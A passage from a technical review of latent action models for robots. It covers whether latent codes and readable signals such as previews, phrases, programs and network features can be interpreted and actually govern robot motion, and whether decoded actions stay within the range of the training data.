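Schmidt and Jiang had the true controller actions for their 16 games from the Procgen benchmark, so they could check what their latents encoded. They plotted the latents in two dimensions using UMAP, which keeps neighbouring points together, and coloured each point by its true action. In seven games, including Maze and Miner, the points formed distinct clusters that matched the actions.

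In five other games, including CoinRun and Ninja, the pattern was more fragmented. These games show only the part of the level around the player, so every step brings new scenery into view. The latent has to supply that scenery because the forward model cannot predict it from the previous frame. A code for running right therefore also describes whatever appears at the edge of the screen.

Even where the clusters were clear, an action could have more than one. In BigFish, each true action had four, probably because the same action has different effects in different parts of the game. An overseer could handle this by mapping all four clusters to the same action. It would be worse if one code stood for different actions in different states, because the code alone would no longer identify the action.

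There is some evidence that a latent action's meaning depends on the state. Schmidt and Jiang fitted a decoder to labelled transitions, giving it only the latent as input. With more labels, its performance levelled off below that of a decoder trained while the agent played the game. They think this is probably because the latents depend on the state, which the first decoder wasn't given. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the better decoder also learned from the game's rewards. They also trained a separate model for each game, so a latent from Maze has no defined meaning in Miner.

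### Moving a latent from one video to another

A more direct way to test whether a latent action keeps its meaning is to infer it from one video and give it to the forward model with a frame from another. If the latent means "move left", the model should predict that something in the second video moves left.

In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) applied latents from one video to another, using a model trained on a large collection of YouTube videos. When they applied the latents from a man moving left to a ball in flight, the ball stopped its original motion and moved left. They also applied the latents from a walking man to a video of two people, and only the person closest to the walker's position in the picture began to move.

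Such a code is best described as something like "whatever is at this spot in the picture moves left". Garrido and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the videos, which have no common body for a code to refer to, so the codes describe movement relative to the camera. A person can understand that meaning, but it isn't about the robot. If the camera moves, the same code may refer to a different object.

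Training a small network to translate known robot actions into latents revealed the dependence on the camera. Given only the action, the network learned to output a latent that produced no movement. It also needed information from the images to output the right one.

A transplant would be misleading if the latent contained the next frame, because the forward model would reproduce a picture instead of applying a movement. To check, Garrido and colleagues joined unrelated videos. A latent that could hold a whole frame would have let the model predict the first frame after the cut, but the prediction error there at least doubled with every type of latent they tried.

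They also ran a round-trip test, in which they inferred a latent from video A, applied it to video B, inferred a latent again from the result, and applied that to video A. The prediction error on videos of human activity rose by between 3% and 34%, depending on the type of latent, so the model could usually recover the latent it had transferred. However, a low error does not establish that the latent had the same effect in both videos, so someone has to check the intermediate result in video B. If a latent meant "left" in video A and "up" in video B, and the inverse model translated "up" in video B back into the same latent, the round trip would add no error.

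In *LAPT-Scale*, Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried the same kind of transplant on first-person videos of hands at work, exchanging latents within three pairs of videos. The hands and objects in each second video changed direction while the scene stayed mostly the same. These three illustrated examples show that such a transfer is possible, but not how often it works. Xiang and colleagues also caution that these latents may not match the movements a robot can control independently.

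### Keeping the meaning the same across scenes

Part of the reason that meanings drift is that training never compares the codes from different videos. It compares each prediction with the next frame of the same clip. Both models see the current frame, so they can use one code for "forward" in a forest and another in a street without any increase in the loss. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Olaf-World*, propose to use the visible effect of an action as a common reference. Their method adds three steps to training:

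1. A fixed, previously trained video model turns each frame into a list of features. The average change in these features over a short clip gives an effect direction τ.
2. A small network converts the average latent for the same clip into a direction u in the same feature space.
3. An extra loss, 1 − cos(u, τ), penalises any angle between the two directions.

If walking forward changes the features in a similar way in the forest and the street, the extra loss encourages similar codes in both.

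To test the result, Jiang and colleagues used videos with eight labelled actions, four for walking and four for turning the camera. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the latent's numbers, to identify the action. They then applied a probe trained on first-person videos to third-person ones, and the reverse. The scores in this table run from 0 to 1 and weight each action equally. The earlier model is AdaWorld, a latent action model trained without the extra loss.

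| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | Earlier model | With the extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | First-person | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| First-person | Third-person | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Third-person | Third-person | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Third-person | First-person | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The improvement is substantial, but changing the viewpoint still lowers the score by about 0.2 to 0.25 points. Much of the remaining confusion involved looking left and right. Jiang and colleagues expected this, because the same command produces different visible motion in first-person and third-person views.

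That explanation suggests a limit to the whole approach. If a code's meaning comes from what an action looks like, actions that look alike may receive similar codes even when they differ in ways that matter. For example, until the shell breaks, a gripper squeezing an egg hard may look much the same as one holding it gently.

*One Prior, Two Dynamics* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, examines whether latent actions keep their meaning when applied to a different body. The researchers started both the inverse and the forward model from one large video generator, trained on videos of people handling objects, and then applied human latents to pictures of a robot. A person's reaching motion made the corresponding robot arm reach. They judged these transfers by eye because the paired videos did not match in timing or position. In a numerical test on robot videos,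 a linear probe explained 28% of the variation in the robot's wrist movements, compared with 15% for an earlier model. Some of the meaning carried over from human to robot, but a probe that misses most of the variation would be a poor basis for predicting where a wrist will go.

### Discrete and continuous codes

A codebook lets an overseer check entries one by one, and it also made the clusters that Schmidt and Jiang found simpler and less fragmented. Garrido and colleagues compared a codebook with two kinds of continuous latent, one that training kept sparse (mostly close to zero) and one that training blurred with noise. They varied how tightly each method limited the information in the latent. This table gives the prediction error on videos of human activity before and after the round trip between two videos.

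| Type of latent | Limit on information | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Tight | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Sparse | Loose | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Noisy | Tight | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Noisy | Loose | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Discrete | Tight | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Discrete | Loose | 0.27 | 0.29 |

The discrete codes lost the least accuracy in the round trip, but even before it their predictions were only a little better than those of a model with no latent at all. When a man walked into a scene, the continuous latents reproduced him fairly well, while the discrete ones produced something closer to a moving blob. Even after the round trip, the loosely limited continuous latents had lower errors than any discrete version.

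Xiang and colleagues report a larger gap on LARY, a benchmark that tests how well a linear probe can recognise human actions from latents. Their discrete model reached 23.2%, while a continuous model with the ordinary prediction loss reached 67.5%. Their full method, which adds losses for appearance, objects and motion, reached 71.3%. The discrete model also reconstructed frames very poorly, so a larger or better-trained codebook might have narrowed the gap. The researchers who ran these comparisons were also proposing a continuous method.

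Whether discrete codes are the right choice depends on how many different movements the robot needs. They performed well in Garrido and colleagues' tests of simple arm movements and navigation, and a short codebook suits a game with a few buttons. For varied work with the hands, a short codebook has to group many movements under one entry. An overseer could easily look up that entry's name, but it would be too vague for them to tell, for example, whether a knife will stop before it reaches a finger.

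### Richer codes are not simpler codes

A latent action with only two dimensions, like the axes of a joystick, is simpler to understand than the robot's own actions, but policies can use much larger latents. *ViDAL* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a clear example, with action-encoded latents. People often describe latent actions as a compressed form of the robot's actions, which can wrongly suggest that these larger latents are also simpler to understand.

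Their encoder takes a chunk of recorded robot actions, shortens it fourfold in time, and describes each remaining step with 16 numbers for a two-armed robot. That is an average of four numbers for each original time step. During training, the latent also has to help another network predict what the cameras will see next. Xu and colleagues then compared the latents with the original action chunks on 50 simulated tasks:

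| | Raw actions | Latent actions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in the largest component | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Components needed for 95% of the variance | 14 | 40 |
| Participation ratio | 4.7 | 14.6 |

The participation ratio estimates how many directions the data really use. If λᵢ is the variance along component i, the ratio is

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

This measure equals 1 when all the variance lies along one direction and n when the variance is spread evenly over n directions. By this measure, the latents use about three times as many directions as the raw actions.

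These latents raised the success rate of π₀.₅, the VLA policy that Xu and colleagues used, from 54.3% to 65.5% on the simulated tasks. But someone trying to understand the latent through its main components would have to study 40 instead of 14, and the original 14 at least describe joint or hand movements.

Variance is an imperfect measure of complexity. The KL term pulls every number in the latent towards the same bell curve, which can even out the variances without adding information and may explain some of the difference in the table. Even so, the figures show that encoding an action does not necessarily make it simpler, because the latent contains fewer numbers than the action chunk but its variance is spread over more directions.

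### What a plot or a probe can establish

Researchers often support claims of interpretability with a two-dimensional plot in which points of the same colour lie together. The experimenters coloured the Procgen plots by the true actions, which they already knew. An overseer watching a new robot would not have those labels. UMAP also preserves neighbourhoods better than distances or directions, so moving to the right on the plot has no fixed meaning.

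A plot of the two largest principal components avoids that problem but can leave out most of the variance. In the latents that Xu and colleagues studied, the largest component accounts for 15.6% of the variance and the second cannot account for more, so the plot shows at most 31.2%. Two actions that overlap in the plot could be far apart in the remaining dimensions.

An accurate linear probe is better evidence, because it demonstrates that the latent contains information about the action in an accessible form. It does not demonstrate that a person can read the numbers. A probe computes a weighted sum w·z. If someone scrambles the latent with an invertible matrix R, new weights give exactly the same answer:

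w·z = (Rᵀw)·(R⁻¹z)

The best possible linear probe is therefore equally accurate whether the latent has separate dials or a set of thoroughly mixed taps.

A probe can also miss unwanted content. *One Prior, Two Dynamics* (Jiang and colleagues) compared inverse models built from different video models. The version based on V-JEPA 2, a model trained to predict video features, had the best probe scores, with four camera controls identified at once in 88.6% of first-person cases and 96.1% of third-person ones. This was slightly ahead of the version based on the video generator. But other probes could also recover much of the source video's average colour from the V-JEPA 2 version's latents (R² between 0.51 and 0.82), and traces of the source scene appeared in transplanted videos. The leak did not always damage control, since this version followed the camera's position more accurately in third-person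 scenes. It would still make it harder to say what a code stands for, because two codes for the same turn could differ with the colour of the walls.

Xiang and colleagues trained five versions of their continuous model with different losses, and the versions with higher LARY probe scores produced policies with higher success rates in simulation, from 74.2% for the lowest to 89.3% for the highest. This supports using the benchmark to choose latents for training. To test whether people can interpret those latents, experimenters would have to show someone what a code does in several scenes and ask them to predict its effect in a new one.

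### Translating a code instead of reading it

*From Video to Control* (Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways of using unlabelled video to control robots and places latent actions between two other approaches. In one, a policy maps video directly to actions, with no separate intermediate step to inspect. In the other, a model predicts something a person can look at, such as a goal image or a path, and a controller follows it. A latent action is a separate step that engineers can record, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it may mix changes the robot controls with other changes, and that its connection to real actions may fail in new conditions. They consider images and paths more transparent, although mistakes in perception can then dominate what the robot does.

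The best reply is that engineers can translate the codes, so nobody has to read the raw numbers. They can tie the codes to visible effects, as Jiang and colleagues did, or add a small share of labelled actions during training, as recommended in the linear analysis. They can then fit a translator that turns each code into a phrase such as "look left". If the latent is scrambled, the translator can undo the scrambling.

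This answer is convincing for a robot with a fixed camera and a short list of movements, because engineers can test the translation of each movement. It is much weaker for a robot that works in unfamiliar places. The probe trained on first-person videos scored 0.81 on the same kind of video and 0.63 on video from a new viewpoint, and it produced an output in both cases. An overseer would need the translator to signal when conditions differ from those in which engineers tested it, because the robot is most likely to do something unexpected in untested conditions.

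## Whether a readable preview or label governs the motion

A translator of that kind gives the overseer a phrase to read instead of a code. Other systems offer a predicted video, a written plan, a program, or the activity of a feature inside the policy's network. All of these are easier to read than a latent action, but a signal can match the robot's behaviour most of the time without influencing it.

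### Dependence, plausibility and correlation

Suppose a robot displays "reaching for the mug" and then reaches for the mug. The message is plausible, because there is a mug on the table and someone asked for coffee. It also correlates with the motion if the two have always matched before. But the robot might compute both separately from the same camera image. To test whether the message controls the motion, someone has to change it to "reaching for the plate", keep everything else the same, and see whether the arm goes to the plate.

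A readable signal m is faithful if the action depends on it. When someone replaces m with m′ and the situation s stays the same, the action should change to one that m′ describes. In the notation of causal inference, the test concerns

P(a | do(m = m′), s)

where "do" means that an experimenter sets the signal instead of waiting for it to take that value.

An overseer who only wants to veto bad actions needs an accurate preview or label, but the motion doesn't have to depend on it, just as people can use a weather forecast that has no effect on the weather. The danger is that a preview or label computed separately from the motion can match it in familiar situations and differ from it in unfamiliar ones. An overseer who wants to redirect the robot by editing the preview or label does need the motion to depend on it.

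*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) defines a stricter version for self-driving cars. The paper's policy writes a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre such as "turn right", and then outputs a trajectory. The text counts as faithful only if the scene affects the trajectory solely through the text. Taken literally, this is too strict, because "turn right" does not specify the curve of the road, and a car steering by those words alone would soon leave its lane. It is more reasonable to require that the text determine the manoeuvre while the cameras supply the detail.

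Overwriting the text throughout training would be impractical, so Foutter and colleagues trained a critic, Pinocchio, to judge whether the text and the trajectory agree. It makes five checks, such as whether the description fits the camera image and whether the trajectory carries out the stated manoeuvre. A faithful policy would pass them all, but so could one that computes its trajectory some other way and writes a matching description. On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, a policy trained with the critic passed all five checks 61.4% of the time, against 43.4% for one trained only to reduce trajectory error. Google's Gemini model supplied the critic's training labels and also judged these results, so part of the gain may be agreement with Gemini.

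The same researchers used an image generator to add hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 scenes. In one scene, the policy trained only on trajectory error generated text saying it should slow down, then sped up. The policy trained with the critic gave a suitable explanation and a matching manoeuvre in 7.6% of the scenes (five), and the best of the other policies did so in 4.6% (three). Both results are poor, and the difference is too small to separate the two policies. The experiment changed the scene and left the text to the policy, so it could show whether the text and the trajectory both responded to a hazard, but not whether the trajectory depended on the text.

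### Video decoded from the action latent

Because Xu and colleagues trained ViDAL's action-encoded latents to help predict camera images, an engineer can decode the same latent in two ways:

1. A video encoder compresses the current camera image into a visual code v₀.
2. A small predictor combines v₀ with the latent action z and outputs a visual code for the coming frames, v̂ = P(v₀, z).
3. A video decoder turns v̂ into frames that a person can watch.
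4. Separately, the action decoder turns z into a chunk of robot actions, a = φ(z).

This action decoder receives only z, so a given latent always produces the same commands. The predictor also needs the current image, because the same commands have different visible effects in different scenes.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the result with one recording from a single-armed robot and one from a two-armed robot. The predicted frames followed the real ones in the objects' locations, the gripper's pose and the moments of contact, but two examples cannot establish how often the preview is right. The researchers used the preview only for analysis. When the robot is working, the latent goes straight to the action decoder without producing a video.

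The preview is a forecast, and the motion would not depend on it even if it ran live. The frames and the actions both come from z, so changing z changes both, but editing the frames would leave the robot's actions unchanged. The preview has an advantage over a video generated from the instruction alone because it starts from the latent that the robot is about to execute. If it were accurate enough, an overseer could use it to decide whether to veto the motion. But the predictor learned from demonstrations, and in an unfamiliar state it might show the gripper closing on a cup that the real gripper misses.

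When a controller follows a predicted image or path, changing the prediction should change the motion. Zheng and colleagues point out in their survey that a particular robot may be unable to carry out even a visually accurate prediction. An overseer can therefore be wrong about what will happen even when the prediction governs what the robot attempts.

### Words that set what the joystick does

Language can also enter before decoding. *LILA* (language-informed latent actions; Karamcheti, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) adds a typed or spoken-style instruction to the context of a joystick decoder. With the instruction "place the cereal bowl on the tray", one joystick axis might control the hand's distance from the bowl and the other its pose relative to the point where it should grip. The researchers trained the decoder on demonstrations paired with crowdworkers' descriptions, so that it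 would cope with the different ways people refer to the same task.

Users drove a seven-joint arm through five tasks with a two-axis joystick. LILA did better than both direct control of the robot's hand and a policy that carried out the instruction by itself, and users preferred it. They also moved the arm significantly more smoothly with LILA than with direct control. The clearest evidence that LILA depends on language comes from a version without the language input, which the researchers left out of the user study. Its decoder was unintuitive and could not make progress on any task.

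So the words matter, although replacing them with other words and checking that the controls change to match would be a more precise test than removing them. The sentence also covers a whole task, so it tells the user what the joystick is for, but the user still has to learn what each push does. Cui and colleagues tested LILA as the instruction-only version and found it too coarse for lining up a gripper.

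### Words that the robot states before it moves

With LILA, the words come from the person, whereas the policy in *RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) generates its own phrase before every action. It queries one large vision-language model twice, first with the camera image and the task to get a short phrase such as "move arm forward", then with the image, task and phrase to get the action. The phrase thus serves as a latent action, and the second query serves as the decoder.

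The training phrases came from the robot's recordings. At each step, software found the largest components of the movement and put them into words, such as "move arm forward and close gripper". This produced over 2,500 different phrases without human labelling, each describing a movement the robot had made.

A person can replace the phrase while the robot is working, which is the test needed to show whether the phrase governs the motion. While the arm was closing a pistachio jar, the experimenters told it to move away from the jar, an unusual instruction for that task, and it did. On eight difficult tasks, the robot succeeded in nearly every trial when people corrected the phrases as needed, compared with 40% of trials without corrections.

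The phrase only partly determines the motion. In one scene, "move arm forward" also steered the hand towards a napkin dispenser and tilted it. In another, the arm angled down and the gripper turned to avoid a cereal dispenser under the same command. A command to move left over a bowl can overshoot it. The second query depends on the scene, just as a joystick decoder depends on the state, but the rough meaning of the words stays the same wherever the arm is. An overseer can therefore rely on the phrase for the direction of the motion, but has to watch how far the arm moves.

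The phrases also help people find faults. After some further training, the robot often gripped an oatmeal packet and then got stuck, and the display showed that it kept predicting "close gripper". Belkhale and colleagues suggest "move arm up" as a follow-up correction. Training on 30 corrected attempts per task raised the average success rate from 40% to 63%. The corrections changed only which phrase the policy should choose.

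Newer policies often write several steps of reasoning before they act, and the evidence that their actions depend on that reasoning is weaker. *Do What You Say* (2025) uses the term "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap" for the mismatch between a policy's written plan and the physical outcome of its actions. *Fast ECoT* (2025) measures dependence by making the policy act after some number of reasoning steps and comparing that action with the one it would have taken after finishing. If the two actions are close, the remaining steps made little difference. The distance was notably small when the policy had to act before writing anything, probably because it had started as OpenVLA, a model that learned to act without reasoning. Even a large distance would prove only that the text has some effect on the action, since nonsense text might change it too.

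### Latents that decode into programs or sentences

In the systems described so far, the decoder outputs a motion, and the readable signal is produced in addition to it. A decoder can also produce readable output directly. *LEAPS*, the system in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021), learns a latent space of programs. Its decoder turns a latent into a sequence of program tokens in a small language designed for the tasks. For a new task, the system searches the latent space, decodes each candidate, runs the resulting program and keeps the one that earns the most reward.

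Nobody can tell from the numbers in the latent why the search settled on that point, but people can read the program it decodes to. Suppose the program is "repeat: if the way ahead is clear, step forward; otherwise turn left". A reader can see that the robot will turn left at every wall and that the program has no instruction to stop. The program passes the dependence test by construction because the computer executes the text itself, so changing "left" to "right" makes the robot turn right.

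This is evidence against the view that an agent can't be overseen if its choices are opaque. The overseer can't see how the system chose a program but can read the whole program, and because the system chooses it before acting, there is time to read it or run it in simulation. The overseer still can't tell from the code what its terms correspond to in the world. If a camera and a neural network determine whether "the way ahead is clear", the code can be correct and the robot may still walk into a glass door. This kind of oversight also requires programs short enough to follow.

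Similarly, when a dialogue agent picks a latent and decodes it into a sentence, the sentence is the action, so a person or a filter can read it before the agent sends it. This shows what the agent will say, but not what it is trying to achieve. Unlike a program, which specifies what happens next in each case it covers, a polite question in a negotiation could begin many different strategies.

### Steering features inside the policy

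Researchers can also look for readable signals among a policy's activations, the numbers that its network computes on the way to an action. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the activations h of one layer as a sum of a few directions:

h ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here b is a constant, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is how active that feature is at the moment. Training allows only a small number of features to be active at once, in the hope that each will stand for something a person can name, such as the gripper closing. To test whether behaviour depends on a feature, experimenters multiply its activity by a factor α:

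h′ = h + (α − 1)fᵢdᵢ

Setting α to 0 switches the feature off, and a value above 1 amplifies it.

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues looked for features whose activity changed at recurring events such as a grasp or a release. When they switched off the five highest-ranked features in OpenVLA one at a time, the average success rate fell from 68.0% to 48.8%. When they switched off randomly chosen features instead, the rate was 68.7%.

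The results for π₀.₅ depended on where the researchers intervened. In the part that processes images and language, no single feature made much difference. In the part that generates actions, switching off almost any top-ranked feature made the policy fail nearly every time. This shows that the policy needs the feature, but not that the feature means "grasp", because switching off a feature that every action depends on would also cause failure. In a further test, Jin and colleagues found that the chosen features mattered about as much for other tasks as for the tasks used to select them.

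Some features allowed finer control. Amplifying one feature by half made the simulated robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher, and another feature raised the lift by 7.2 cm in a second task, with success in all 50 trials. The first feature came from the random sample, not from the ranking. On a real arm that had to approach either red or yellow chips, suppressing a feature moved the hand farther from the chips named in the instruction. However, Jin and colleagues could not reliably control which colour the arm approached, and they kept the changes small because a strong intervention could make the arm move violently.

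The SAE's features also evidently missed something that the robot needed. The SAE's approximation accounted for over 90% of the variation in OpenVLA's activations at every layer tested. But when the researchers replaced the activations with this approximation, the robot succeeded in only 34.8% of trials with the best layer and almost none with the other three.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) steered VLA policies by holding individual neurons at a fixed high value. Many neurons in these policies push the network towards a recognisable group of words because of its earlier training on language. In simulation, activating neurons associated with "fast" produced on average 28% more hand movement than activating those associated with "slow". On a real arm, the "low" neurons gave the lowest paths and the "slow" ones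 the slowest movements, but "high" and "fast" looked much like no steering. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered commands, while the researchers recorded what the steered policy would have done. They also warn that a neuron associated with "up" in one model or task may do something else in another.

### When a label names the wrong thing

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, replaced many features at once. They recorded a policy's activations during one task and inserted them while the robot faced a different scene and instruction. With π₀.₅, the robot's actions then resembled the first task rather than the second 99.6% of the time, excluding near-ties. For two other policies, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5, the figures were 52.1% and 57.0%, little better than chance.

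The activations governed π₀.₅'s motion, but "go to this spot on the table" would have been a more accurate label for them than the task they came from, such as "put the plushie in the bowl". Grant and colleagues tested the task label on a real arm by moving the object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 trials the hand went to the object's old position instead of its new one, and closed on empty air or on whatever block was there. A signal can therefore pass the first half of the dependence test, because changing it changes the action, and fail the second half, because the action does not match the description.

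Single features had less influence than the whole set. Depending on the model, switching off one feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of concept-task combinations, probably because the policies spread each concept over several features.

The opposite failure is a label that is correct and has no effect. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, took scenes in which a policy had learned to pick up one object and changed the instruction to name another object that was visible and within reach. Nothing else changed. They then recorded which object the robot went for:

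| Policy | Setting | Newly named object | Original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | Simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | Simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π₀.₅ | Real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

FastWAM and LingBot-VA also learn to predict video, which did not make them follow the new instruction any better.

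In π₀.₅ and GR00T N1.7, a linear probe could still identify the newly named object from the activations with almost perfect accuracy. An overseer watching a display driven by that probe would have seen "BBQ sauce" while the robot picked up the tomato sauce. The probe's correct reading of what the policy had encoded would not have predicted what the robot was going to do.

The policies did respond to language. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with an unrelated sentence, π₀.₅'s success rate fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on the tasks with different objects and from 98.0% to 11.7% on a set of tasks with different goals. They also found that training on the robot tasks had reorganised the policies' internal representations of the instruction around the scene, and that the instruction contributed less to the actions than images or the robot's own state did. They do not claim to have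 found the cause.

The training data offer a likely explanation. If a scene always comes with the same target, a policy can learn the task from the image without using the noun that names the target. The results of Grant and colleagues fit this explanation. Without any instruction, π₀.₅ still completed 31.6% of tasks where the scene made the goal clear, but only 5.8% where it did not. When told not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials. RT-H's phrases differ because they come from the movement itself and change from moment to moment within a scene, so they contain information about the next action that the policy can't get from the image alone. A readable signal is most likely to govern the motion if training has made it the best source of information the policy needs.

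None of these experiments isolates a latent action space. But a policy that outputs latent actions would compute them from similar activations, so a label read from those activations could fail in the same ways.

### What it costs to make the robot follow the signal

Programs and RT-H's short phrases are the strongest candidates to pass the dependence test. LILA's instructions pass a weaker version, since removing them makes the controls useless. Video decoded alongside the action fails the test, even if it is a good forecast. Written reasoning and internal features pass in some policies but not others, so engineers would have to test each signal in the policy they intend to use.

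RT-H's main drawback is that it runs two queries one after the other, which doubles the time needed for each action. This delay is serious in a model with 55 billion parameters. Belkhale and colleagues removed nearly all of it by predicting each phrase one step early, so that both queries could run together. The robot then acts on a phrase chosen from a slightly older image, but RT-H still beat RT-2, a similar policy without the phrases, by 15 percentage points on average. RT-H did much worse when arbitrary numbers replaced the readable phrases.

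Longer reasoning takes more time, and trying to save time can weaken the link between the reasoning and the action. The fastest version of *Fast ECoT* lets the robot keep acting while it is still writing, and its actions generally depended less on the text, probably because the two referred to different moments. In the driving experiments, training with the critic improved the agreement between words and motion but increased the trajectory error by about 4%, and the better agreement doesn't prove that the motion depends on the words.

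Training a latent to predict video does not seem to reduce skill. In Xu and colleagues' simulated tasks, removing the video objective lowered π₀.₅'s success rate by about 3 percentage points. Showing the preview to an overseer would add the time needed to predict and decode frames to the delay of having a person approve every chunk. Programs avoid the approval delay because the person can read them in advance, but the robot can then do only what its programming language can express. Some motions, such as tilting a bottle by the right amount as it empties, are easy to demonstrate but hard to program.

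## How decoded actions leave the range of the training data

A learned decoder may keep a robot's actions similar to the recorded actions it was trained on, but this depends on several conditions that can fail. Researchers sometimes claim that the similarity holds whatever latent a policy picks. Im, Kolobov and colleagues (2026) write in *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies* that optimising the latent for a fixed decoder "naturally confines the resulting policy to the data manifold". Whether this is true also depends on what "manifold" means. If it were true, an overseer could rule out any motion that nobody had demonstrated.

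### Three meanings of "the manifold"

For a robot in state s, the word can refer to any of these sets:

- the actions that the training data cover at s, which are the part of the support that belongs to this state
- the actions that the decoder can output at s, as z runs over every latent the policy may pick
- the outcomes that the robot can physically produce from s

Suppose an open gripper is 3 cm from a cup. In the demonstrations it approached cups at 2 to 5 cm per second, but a decoder trained on them might output anything from 1 to 8 cm per second. An approach at 7 cm per second is then outside the data, although the decoder can output it and the motors, which can reach 50 cm per second, can carry it out. Even at the motors' top speed, the hand moves only 2.5 cm in a control step of a twentieth of a second, so it can't reach the cup in one step. A video-inferred latent that stands for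 "the gripper touches the cup one step from now" therefore represents an outcome the robot can't produce, however often people in the videos touched cups. The decoder will still turn that latent into some motion, and the hand will end up somewhere else.

It is hard to check which actions the data cover. Joint angles and camera images vary continuously, so a set of recordings almost never contains exactly the same state twice. In practice, the actions covered at s are those the demonstrators might have taken there, which have to be estimated from what they did in similar states.

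### The argument that a latent policy stays in support

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed set of recordings, without letting the robot try new actions. A separate network, the critic, estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward after action a in state s. For actions unlike any in the recordings, this estimate can be arbitrarily wrong, and no new experience corrects it. A policy trained to maximise Q therefore tends to choose actions whose reward the critic overestimates. Designers need to keep the policy to actions similar to those in the recordings while still letting it choose the best of them.

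Zhou, Bajracharya and Held (2020), in *PLAS*, do this with action-encoded latents. They train a conditional VAE on the recorded state-action pairs and freeze its decoder. They then train a policy that outputs a latent, z = π(s), which the decoder turns into an action. The policy's last layer keeps each number in z between −2 and 2. This is two standard deviations of the prior, the standard bell curve towards which the KL term pulls the codes. Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

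1. In a given state, the decoder turns latents that are probable under the prior into actions that are probable in the data.
2. The policy can output only latents that are probable under the prior.
3. The policy acts only in states like those in the data.

If all three premises hold, the policy's actions stay in the support. Zhou and colleagues say only that this outcome is likely. They mention the premise about states in passing, when they note that unfamiliar states do not occur during training.

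In one experiment, PLAS controlled a real robot that had to slide its gripper along the edge of a cloth by touch. The training data were about 7,000 time steps from an earlier learning run and five expert attempts. PLAS performed about as well as the expert, while an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained on the same data did worse than plain imitation. The experiments measured reward, though, not how often the actions left the support of the data.

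Zhou and colleagues also let the policy leave the decoder's range by adding a small correction to the decoded action. In a simulated walking task with actions between −1 and 1, corrections of up to 0.1 raised the score from 44.6 to 66.9, but corrections of up to 0.5 lowered it to 39.2. In a hopping task with data of similar quality, corrections of up to 0.1 lowered the score from 32.9 to 17.5. Actions outside the data can therefore raise the score, but nobody could have known from the data alone how large a correction was safe for each robot.

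### Unfamiliar states

A conditional decoder is trained only on states from the recordings, but on a working robot it outputs an action in every state the robot reaches. In a state unlike any in the data, no recording determined what that action should be, even for the most ordinary latent, z = 0. This is probably why users lost control of conditional autoencoders when they steered the arm away from the demonstrated positions.

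A defender of the argument could say that such states should be rare. If the robot starts in a familiar state and takes a familiar action, it should arrive in another familiar state, because the recordings include what happened next. Alles, Becker-Ehmck and colleagues (2024) reason this way in *Constrained Latent Action Policies for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, where they say it will be hard for their policy to reach states outside the data.

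Small errors add up, however. Suppose the robot has a 99.9% chance of staying in familiar states at each step. After 500 steps, or 25 seconds at 20 actions a second, the chance that it has stayed in them throughout is 61%. Someone may also move the cup or bump the arm, which puts the robot in an unfamiliar state whatever its policy does.

### Improbable latents

Limiting each number in z separately can still leave z as a whole far from the training data. Take a latent with 20 numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. A typical sample lies about √20, or 4.5, from the origin. If each number is limited to between −2 and 2, the corners of the allowed region are 2√20, or 8.9, from the origin. The prior density at a corner is about 10⁻¹³ times the density at the typical distance, and only one random sample in 250 million lies that far out. If the codes in training followed the prior,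 the decoder was never trained on latents near a corner, yet the policy may output one.

The box also excludes ordinary latents, since about 61% of random samples have at least one number beyond ±2. The mismatch is much milder with a joystick's two dimensions, where the corner is 2.8 from the origin and about one sample in 55 lies farther out.

Training for high value can push a policy to the edges. Im and colleagues found that the latents kept growing when nothing limited them, a failure they call "norm explosion". With a limit of ±2 on each number, the policy often got stuck near the boundary, where the gradients that guide training fade. Both versions did significantly worse on simulated manipulation tasks than a version that placed every latent on a sphere:

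z = √d · l / ‖l‖

Here l is the raw output of the policy network and d is the number of dimensions. Im and colleagues also train the decoder on latents from this sphere, so every latent it receives from the policy is at the same distance from the origin as those it was trained on. This removes the problem of the corners, but some directions on the sphere may still decode to actions that no person demonstrated.

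Alles and colleagues let the limit vary with the state. Their model predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the latents in each state, and the policy must stay within a set number of standard deviations of the mean. In simulated walking, limits between 0.5 and 3 gave similar results on all but the most varied dataset. With a limit of 10, or none at all, performance collapsed during training. The version with no limit still acted through a learned decoder, and its critic badly overestimated the value of its actions. This is good evidence that the decoder alone does not keep a policy's actions within the range of the training data.

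The best limit varies by dataset. Zhou and colleagues found that 2 usually worked well, but 0.5 was best for two of their simulated datasets.

### Points between demonstrated actions

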